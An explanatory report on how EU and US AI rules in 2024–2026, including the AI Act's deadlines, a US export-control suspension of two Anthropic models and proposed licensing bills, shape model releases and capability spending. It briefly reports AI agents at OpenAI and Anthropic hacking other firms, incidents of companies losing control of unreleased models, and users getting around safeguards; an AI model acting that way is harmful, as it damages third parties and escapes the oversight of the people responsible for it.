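Apple, which is not in GovAI's data, said in June 2024 that it would withhold several features from the EU, including Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools, because of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Apple argued that making its systems work with competitors' products, as the law requires, could weaken privacy and security.

The DMA explains Apple's delay in bringing Apple Intelligence to iPhones in the EU much better than data protection law does. From October 2024 people in the EU could use it on a Mac set to American English, but iPhone users had to wait until the following spring. The DMA's duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, while the GDPR applies to both. The delay could also have been a bargaining tactic, since Apple opposed the DMA and may have wanted its customers to notice the law's drawbacks.

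Apple and Meta also declined to sign the EU's AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to prepare for the AI Act. This is weak evidence of their intentions, because Anthropic and the French developer Mistral had not signed it either.

### The AI Act's dates

The European Union's AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties start on different dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of them. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the combined text.

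| Rule | Applies from | Products already on the market | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 | Some reason to release before August 2025 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | Systems released before that date have until December 2, 2026 | A small reason to launch in July 2026 |
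| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as some hiring software | December 2, 2027, moved from August 2, 2026 | Exempt until the design changes significantly | A reason to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design alone |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028, moved from August 2, 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly | The same, with eight more months |

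High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The extra time for older general-purpose models seems to have had little effect on the largest developers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. Each could have had two more years to comply if it had launched a week earlier. Developers replace their models so often that two years would have covered most of a model's useful life, but they would still have needed a compliance team for the next model, so the extra time would have saved them little. A smaller developer that rarely releases a new model would have gained more.

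### What the 2026 postponement changed

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. The first version tied the new date to the standards being ready and set December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The final law fixed the dates instead, which makes it easier for a company to plan a launch just before the rules apply.

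For eight months, however, companies had to guess whether the postponement would pass. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. A company that had ignored the proposal and spent $10 million to be ready by August could have kept the money for another 16 months, a delay worth about $1.3 million at the discount rate in the factory example. It may also have to redo some of the work once the standards exist. Companies that bet on the delay avoided the early spending and the risk of redoing work, and they will probably take the 2027 date less seriously. Kydland and Prescott described this problem with threats that officials have reason to drop.

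The postponement also reduced the reward for launching early. In the grandfathering example, launching just before a rule two years away has a present value of 48.6, which falls to about 42.2 if the rule moves back 16 months. Each company has slightly less reason to hurry, but more companies can finish a product in time, so more products will probably escape the rule.

Under the 2026 law, a company that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can go on selling units of the same type and model without new certification. It must comply in full if it significantly changes the design. This exemption could greatly benefit a manufacturer whose device stays the same for ten years, but a software company that updates its product every month could gain very little, and it has to guess which updates count as significant. Either kind of company may put off improvements,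 including ones that make the product safer, to keep its exemption.

The Omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed changes to the GDPR, from the same package, were still under negotiation. The EU thus postponed rules that had little to do with the delays GovAI counted and left unchanged the law behind most of those delays. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute writes that a separate review of copyright rules could also make releases harder.

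### Since enforcement began

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

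A fine of that size would rarely justify staying out of Europe. If a company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and keeps 30 percent of that as profit, staying out for a year costs it 6 percent of its worldwide revenue, twice the largest fine. Losing access after launch is a bigger risk than the fine, because customers may already depend on the product, but a company that never launches is certain to go without those customers.

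Developers also had reason to expect lenient enforcement at first. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes an approach that starts with technical discussions with companies and uses formal powers if those fail. Lawfare reported concerns that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, had too few staff.

Some companies were already selling models without meeting every duty under the Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found obvious gaps in the published summaries, none of which named the specific websites that the developer had crawled. Some of the missing summaries may be for older models that have until 2027, but the gaps in the published ones suggest that developers did not delay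 releases until their paperwork was complete.

The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules arose from incidents at AI companies, Euronews reported in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), so it did not concern a release. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the AI Act reaches. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

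The dispute matters for release decisions because a company might hope to avoid the Act by keeping a model to itself. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. If so, a developer that withholds a model could still have to meet some of the Act's duties, without any European revenue to pay for them. The Act would then give it less reason to withhold the model, and might also affect how it develops one.

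GovAI's data end two months before enforcement began, so they can't show whether the new powers delayed any releases. The clearest limits on European access in 2026 came from US companies and the US government. The Next Web reported that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June to share it. GovAI notes that US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Mythos and the more widely available Fable. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the US government had requested this, according to Proton, a Swiss software company that sells competing services.

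## How did government review change AI releases in the United States in 2026?

At the start of 2026, no federal law required developers to show frontier models to the US government before releasing them, and that was still true in December. By then, though, a government directive had led Anthropic to switch off two models three days after launch, and officials had influenced which customers got one of OpenAI's models first. Companies could have predicted only some of this from public documents.

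| Date in 2026 | Event | What a developer could have known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users | Anthropic chose this itself |
| May | CAISI makes new testing agreements with developers | The companies involved had agreed to the terms |
| May 21 | President Trump calls off the signing of an order with a 90-day review window | Executives had planned to attend |
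| June 2 | Trump signs an order with a voluntary window of up to 30 days | The subject, though not the final length |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Neither the legal tool nor the timing |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers | OpenAI had agreed to it; most of its customers had no say |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on Anthropic's models | A partial release the week before was a hint |
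| August | The White House finalizes its testing framework | The due date, but not the contents |
| September 29 | The White House announces a second order and an accord with AI companies | The accord had no deadlines until December |

### From 90 days to 30

In April, Anthropic voluntarily limited the initial release of Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, to selected organizations. The May agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, were also voluntary.

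Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an order on early government access to new models. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives but canceled the event. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and said, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way," PBS reported. Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

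The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before the developer released it to other trusted partners. The signed order cut the maximum to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). It also added the commerce secretary to the officials the government must consult, which mattered ten days later.

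The difference between those windows is large for a product with a short life. At the rate in the factory example, discounting alone would make a 90-day delay cost less than 3 percent of a product's value. But a model might earn money evenly for six months before a rival's better model replaces it on a date the developer can't change. A 14-day wait would then cost 8 percent of its revenue, a 30-day wait 16 percent and a 90-day wait about half. The wait costs less if it overlaps with testing the developer would do anyway.

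Under the order of June 2, national security agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, may give the government early access and help choose the first outside users. Officials had until August 1 to design this process, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

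The order disclaims any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted by the law firm Taft in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers still decided when to release a model, and the government got no veto, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*.

A careful company would still have seen some risk of delay. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so a developer that joined the process and then ran a partner preview could wait much longer than 30 days to reach ordinary customers. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Skadden advised developers to consider including the 30 days in their release schedules and warned that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial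 federal oversight.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the order and almost two months before the framework was due. The two models had the same underlying capabilities. Fable had more safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went to selected users.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to issue Anthropic a directive barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). Its older models stayed available.

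The government was worried that people could get around the safeguards meant to keep the models from helping with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details. Anthropic thought the problem was narrow and said models already on the market could do the same things. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases.

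Outsiders can't tell who was right, because most of the public detail about the evidence came from Anthropic, which had a product to defend, and officials may have known things they couldn't publish. But Anthropic's complaint about the process doesn't depend on how serious the flaw was, since a company that receives no written explanation can't easily fix the problem or challenge the decision.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The powers were not new, and a lawyer could have imagined this use of them. Few would have found it as easy to foresee officials using them three days after a launch, against a company that had worked with the government beforehand. Anthropic said that in the preceding weeks it had tested Fable's safeguards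 with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, for thousands of hours in total.

The directive also applied inside the company. The review window in the June 2 order could delay a release, but the developer could still use its model in the meantime. An export control that covers foreign employees can also stop some of the people developing a model's successor from using the model. The directive therefore restricted development as well as deployment for 18 days, though a suspension that short probably did little harm to research.

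The government first relaxed the controls in late June, when it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30, Anthropic said in a notice that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls entirely and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

At the same time, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, to dedicate research teams to the government's concerns, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of safeguard failures (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It is unclear whether officials lifted the controls because of these commitments or would have done so anyway after more testing. Either way, the commitments tied Anthropic more closely to voluntary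 review than the June 2 order required.

### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, while Fable was still unavailable. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who those partners were. It expected to open the model to everyone within weeks. OpenAI said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

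The company described this as voluntary and as the best route to a wider release, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg, as cited by The Next Web (2026), reported that the administration was approving access customer by customer during the preview. Approving customers gives officials more control than receiving a list of names. The arrangement resembled the framework planned in the order, under which developers and officials would choose early partners together, but that framework was not yet in place.

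OpenAI may have wanted a limited release anyway. Developers had used staged releases before, and GPT-5.6 Sol was strong in cybersecurity, where a head start for defenders can be useful. But the government's request came two weeks after it had shown it could make a company withdraw a model, so OpenAI could see the risk of refusing even without a threat.

### What a "voluntary" review can cost

The June 2 order says only that the process it creates is not a licensing requirement. It did not limit the Commerce Department's powers under other laws, and one of those laws was the basis for the directive to Anthropic. Even companies willing to trust a non-binding statement therefore had no promise in the order that the government would leave releases alone.

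For the model that earns money evenly for six months, waiting 30 days costs 16 percent of its revenue, while an 18-day suspension costs about 10 percent. A company that knew a suspension would last only 18 days would therefore do better to launch at once, even if the suspension were certain.

On June 12, however, Anthropic did not know how long the suspension would last. If a company expects a suspension to be permanent, waiting for a 30-day review is worthwhile if the chance of suspension is above 16 percent, provided that the review removes the risk. If it expects a suspension to cost half the model's revenue, the chance must be above 33 percent. A review may only reduce the risk, since Anthropic's testing with the government did not prevent the directive. If the chance of a permanent suspension were still 10 percent after the review, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance without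 the review were above 25 percent.

The sums leave out the harm to customers who had already built products on the model. That harm makes a suspension after launch worse than an equally long delay before launch. Anthropic also had unusual reasons to avoid another suspension. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would have to consider the risk that the government could turn off Anthropic's models at any time.

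Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. According to Bove, Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. If officials made those requests before issuing the directive, other developers would have good reason to treat the next request as close to an order. The Defense Department dispute may instead have made the government quicker to act against Anthropic in particular, in which case a developer on better terms with the administration could expect gentler treatment.

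The directive applied to Fable even though Anthropic described it as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Having so many users may have shortened the suspension, since a long one would have hurt many American customers, but three days is too little time for people to come to depend on a product.

### A finished framework that stayed private

The White House finalized the voluntary testing framework in August, as the order required, but had not published it by September 10, CBS News reported. The test that decides which models are covered is also classified, so a developer may not be able to tell on its own whether its next model will be covered.

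Device reviews in Stern's study were shorter once the FDA had published guidelines, but the White House kept its framework private. That may have been justified, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train models to pass it. But officials could publish the deadlines, the kinds of evidence they want and a way to appeal while keeping the test private. Large developers that talk to officials regularly can learn some of this informally, while smaller developers and foreign customers have to guess.

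In September, US officials also asked developers to test their models in the United States before giving them to Britain's AI Security Institute. Testing with one government after the other takes longer than testing with both at once. Anthropic had worked with both in the weeks before it launched Fable. If each government took 30 days, testing in sequence would add another month and cost the company a further 16 percent of the revenue in the six-month example. A company short of time could skip the British tests, which are also voluntary.

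On September 29 the administration announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. The vice president stressed that the administration preferred to work with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord, which contained four commitments and no deadlines.

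The deadlines were announced on December 3. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of these steps requires a company to wait for approval before releasing a model.

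Releases continued. OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had reached Claude Fable 5.2 by November 17, when the research group Epoch AI published a comparison of the two. OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in under five months. That pace is hard to reconcile with a long review of every version, but it is compatible with a 30-day review that overlaps with a company's own testing. Launch dates don't show how long officials had a model beforehand, so the pace of releases can't show whether the review delayed any of them by a few weeks.

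### Bills that would require review

The events of the summer also changed what Congress was willing to consider. In July the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI, proposed audits, incident reports and an emergency power for the government. That version covered developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. The heavier duties, such as an annual independent audit, applied only to companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

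Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

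*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the model | What a developer needs before release | Status in early December 2026 |
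|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Government approval | Introduced December 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised, Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standard to meet, but the government could block a dangerous model | Proposed without a formal Republican co-sponsor |
| SAFE AI Act, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators placed inside the company | A model that meets government standards; testing also comes before internal use | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

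The MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as part of a larger package from Schiff, is the only one of the three that would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues wrote that it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That is a fairly accurate account of what a prudent developer would do after June, but it overstates the law, since a developer could still legally launch without permission in December.

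The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on November 19, in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would also go further by making developers liable for harm that their models do to third parties through unintended actions. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how much goes into developing them, so CAISI's power would cover building a model as well as releasing it.

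Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could start issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Until then, officials could stop a developer's release without the standards that are supposed to explain when they will use that power. Anthropic was in a similar position in June, although under the act Congress would have authorized the power for this purpose.

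The bills may not become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress that month, which would make a hearing and a vote more likely. But the president could veto a licensing bill, and his administration has said it prefers voluntary cooperation. A developer planning a release for spring 2027 should probably give more weight to what officials might ask for informally than to these bills.

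### Should a frontier model need approval, as a drug does?

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA accepts its evidence that the drug is safe and effective. Supporters of a similar rule for frontier models argue that voluntary testing gives the company being tested too much control. In a letter to Senate leaders in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding standards and mandatory independent evaluation, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Schiff similarly argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress should require companies to accept independent monitors.

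The administration responds that cooperation works faster than legislation. It got six companies to accept external auditors within months, while Congress has yet to pass a bill. But the accord doesn't commit companies that haven't joined, and members can leave. The June directive showed that the government could act against a company without a licensing law, though only abruptly and after the model was in use.

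A drug's side effects fall mainly on the patient, who has some reason to be careful. The victim of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have used the model, so the model's customers have less reason to insist on safeguards. This makes the argument for outside control stronger for AI than for drugs. Lawsuits might provide that control, as they partly did for the medical devices Rogers studied, but they worked best on companies too big to escape a judgment through bankruptcy. A harm on the scale that worries supporters of approval could bankrupt even a big company.

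Testing is a harder problem. The FDA can ask for a clinical trial because researchers know how to run one, and Grennan and Town found that American trials of heart stents gave even European doctors useful information. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that federal proposals rely on evaluation methods, certified assessors and measures of loss of control that do not yet exist. Without them, a license could show little more than that a company had completed the paperwork.

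Supporters can reply that a requirement creates demand for better tests, and that officials already have a classified cyber test to start from. The institute mainly feared that Congress would quickly override state laws and leave a gap while the federal system took years to build. The three December bills avoid that gap by leaving stronger state laws in place, but early approvals could still rest on weak evidence and make customers too confident.

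Delay also matters more for AI models than for drugs. A patent protects a drug for years, but a rival may overtake a model within months, so a model would be outdated before a review as long as an ordinary drug review ended. Trump's worry about losing the lead over China is a version of this objection. A fixed deadline would address much of it, particularly if the developer could release the model when officials missed the date. Officials could also give a lighter review to a model that closely resembles an approved one, as the FDA does with Class II medical devices. Close resemblance is hard to define, however, because a model may have important new abilities even if its version number has barely changed.

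People keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards after its release, whereas an approved drug stays the same chemical. Anthropic said that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to such attempts, so a regulator that required this would probably approve nothing. The FDA approves drugs that have side effects if their benefits outweigh their risks, and a regulator could judge models the same way. It would also need the power to withdraw approval when new evidence appeared.

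Anthropic disabled Fable within hours because customers reached it through the company's own servers. A developer can't do this with a model that people have downloaded, since the copies stay on their computers. Approval before release is therefore more useful for downloadable models than for models the developer can switch off. Even a quick shutdown can't undo an attack that someone carried out in the first few days after launch.

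Some opponents fear that officials would use the power to approve models as leverage in unrelated disputes, and Anthropic's history with the Defense Department gives them some reason for this fear. But officials already have that leverage through export controls, and a statute with written criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would give companies more protection than they had in June. Anthropic itself argued on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process.

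Companies' support for a statute may depend on who writes it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous release. Hashim favors strong rules, and a company that had just lost its main product for 18 days could sincerely want the government to have the power to block releases, but with tight limits. Those limits would determine how much a licensing law changed what developers could expect.

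The comparison with drugs is weakest for products that a company never sells. A drug company earns almost nothing from a drug it can't sell, so by controlling sales the FDA controls most of the drug's uses. An AI developer can still use an unreleased model internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories complained in their letter that companies had not been fully open about incidents where they lost control of unreleased models. A license required only before release would not prevent such incidents, but the SAFE AI Act's testing before internal use might prevent some of them.

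## Do expected rules change how much AI developers spend on capability?

After June 2026, frontier developers had good reason to think releasing a model in the United States had become riskier. The factory example suggests they would have kept spending, because they can reuse most of their chips and research. The published figures show no cut, but they would be unlikely to show one even if it had happened, and they include little detail about how the money is spent.

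### Spending around June 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That slowdown came long before the June suspension of Anthropic's models. There are hints of a further slowdown since, but they are not statistically significant. Even a real dip that summer could reflect a lull between generations of chips rather than regulation, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter ending in July.

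Epoch AI published two other estimates within days of the June 12 directive. On June 11, it estimated that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. On June 16, it estimated that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, a figure listed in *AI data centers*.

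| Measure | Estimate | Why it can't show an effect of June |
|---|---|---|
| New AI computing capacity per quarter | Up 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Buyers probably ordered most of these chips before June |
| Largest single data center | Capacity doubles every seven months | Companies began building these sites well before June |
| Capital spending of five large cloud companies | Due to pass operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 | It projects a trend from before June |

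When the cloud companies spend more than their operations bring in, they have to draw on savings or raise money from investors. Expected rules could therefore reduce spending by making investors nervous, even if the companies' own plans don't change.

FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, revised its view of Anthropic after the suspension. Its central estimate of the company's annual revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The chance that Anthropic would go public by that month fell from about 88 to 78 percent, and the low end of the estimate for its market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. These forecasts are judgments about revenue and financing, not research budgets. They also assumed that Fable 5 would return on July 22, while Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the date as July 1. Still, a company with the same expected revenue has about the same reason to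 train its next model, and a delayed share sale hurts only if the company needs the cash.

Anthropic apparently did not need more money soon. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

### Why a steady total can hide a change

Because the industry is growing so fast, a cut in spending would show up only as slower growth, and nobody can observe how fast spending would have grown otherwise. For example, if chip purchases grew 2.5-fold in a year but would have grown 2.7-fold without doubts about release, developers would have ended up with about 7 percent less new capacity.

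A developer could also cut its capability spending without reducing worldwide chip sales. If chipmakers can sell everything they make, another company will buy the chips from a cancelled order, and the investment moves to that company, perhaps in another country.

The total also combines research with serving customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log how they use their chips and limit the share that goes to improving capabilities. In their illustration, capability research takes 66 percent of a company's computing without a limit. With one, it takes 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent. The company would cut the computing it uses for capability research by about 70 percent without buying fewer chips.

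Doubt about release could also shift computing from customers to research. Suppose a developer uses 60 of its 100 units of computing for research and 40 for customers, and a suspension halves what customers can use. If the developer gives the 20 spare units to its researchers, capability investment rises by a third. This can last only as long as the company has other money, because customers eventually pay for the research.

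### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

The June suspension is among them. In an earlier version of the prospectus, seen by Reuters, the company warned that similar actions could occur again (*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, Business Standard, 2026). *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, according to the filed version, new restrictions could last longer or cover more models. Anthropic also disclosed that employees of some nationalities may need government authorization to use its technology even inside the United States, and that its export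 compliance had not always worked.

Anthropic named its support for AI safety as another source of regulatory risk, saying it could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

These passages are weak evidence of what the company expects. Investors can sue if the share price falls because of a risk that Anthropic left out, while adding an unlikely risk takes only a paragraph. Lawyers therefore include remote dangers alongside probable ones, and companies routinely warn about policy changes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Risk factors also don't include probabilities or budgets. The prospectus is also meant to sell shares, and Mowshowitz thinks the company played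 down both the dangers of AI and what it would give up for safety.

Anthropic's contracts are better evidence. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue. A company is unlikely to commit this much unless it expects to sell far more, which requires releasing models. But the total doesn't show which contracts Anthropic signed before June or what leaving them would cost, so we can't tell from it whether the suspension changed the company's plans.

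Mowshowitz also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow its capability work only if the whole industry does, apart from steps such as admitting outside evaluators. Anthropic's plan depends on using AI to speed up its own research, and it told investors that it would lose to rivals otherwise. This puts it in the position of the factory owner with a rival. A rule that bound only Anthropic might slow it, but expecting such a rule would give it little reason to slow down early.

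### Using the model inside the company

A developer that doubts it can release a model can still use it internally. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors it increasingly relies on its own AI for coding and research.

Suppose a model costs 100 to train and would bring in 150 if released. If it has no other use, training it pays only if the chance of release is above 67 percent. If internal use is worth 40, the threshold falls to 40 percent. If internal use is worth more than 100, the developer should train the model even if it is sure that officials will refuse release. Companies that expect AI to do much of their research may believe they are close to that last case.

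The chart Anthropic published in December included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report. OpenAI's chart also included an unreleased model from November. The charts show that developers keep training while models that are months old remain unreleased. They don't prove that fear of regulators held those models back, since every developer has some models it hasn't released.

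Internal use has its own dangers. Anthropic warned that misaligned behavior, meaning behavior a model's developers did not intend, could introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems or into the training of later models. A rule that covers only release could push a developer toward internal use, which outsiders find hardest to observe. The June directive also covered foreign employees, so it would have reduced the value of internal use too if it had lasted.

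### Staying below a threshold

Some rules apply only to models whose training took more than a certain amount of computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and this brings extra duties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act used a threshold of 10^26. A developer that wants to avoid such duties could keep training just below the threshold and spend the savings elsewhere.

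A developer that kept every training run below 10^26 operations would still have most of its computing capacity free for experiments and customers all year. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve a third of that. At that rate, a data center with the computing power of 700,000 H100s, the largest that Epoch AI knew of in an earlier summary, would reach 10^26 operations in about five days.

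In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably fewer. The company's wording appears in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post. According to the post, the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves through rewards for good results.

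Avoiding the threshold is a poor explanation for this. A company trying to stay under it would have little reason to stop far below it, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic credited its models' gains to better algorithms and reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act's 10^26 threshold was also only a proposal. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to the forum post that the statement does not rule out Mythos and Fable having used more. If they did, Anthropic crossed the threshold for the models that mattered most. Even a model at half of 10^26 would be well above the EU's threshold, so staying under the American figure would not have exempted it from the European duties.

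Better algorithms are a problem for officials who rely on computation thresholds. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds in a year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations one year could be matched the next with about 0.7 × 10^26. A threshold between those figures would cover the first model but not the second, even if nobody had tried to avoid the rule. Officials can lower the threshold, but it would then cover many weaker models trained with older methods.

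Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run in its summary, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so some developers have openly exceeded the regulatory threshold. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people often overestimate the computation behind the company's models, so outside estimates for companies that don't publish their figures deserve some caution.

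### Methods the rule does not measure

A developer can also switch to a training method that a limit doesn't count. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One proposed measure was pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text in the first stage of training.

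Anthropic's chief science officer replied the next month in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit because it does not account for reinforcement learning. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit based on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

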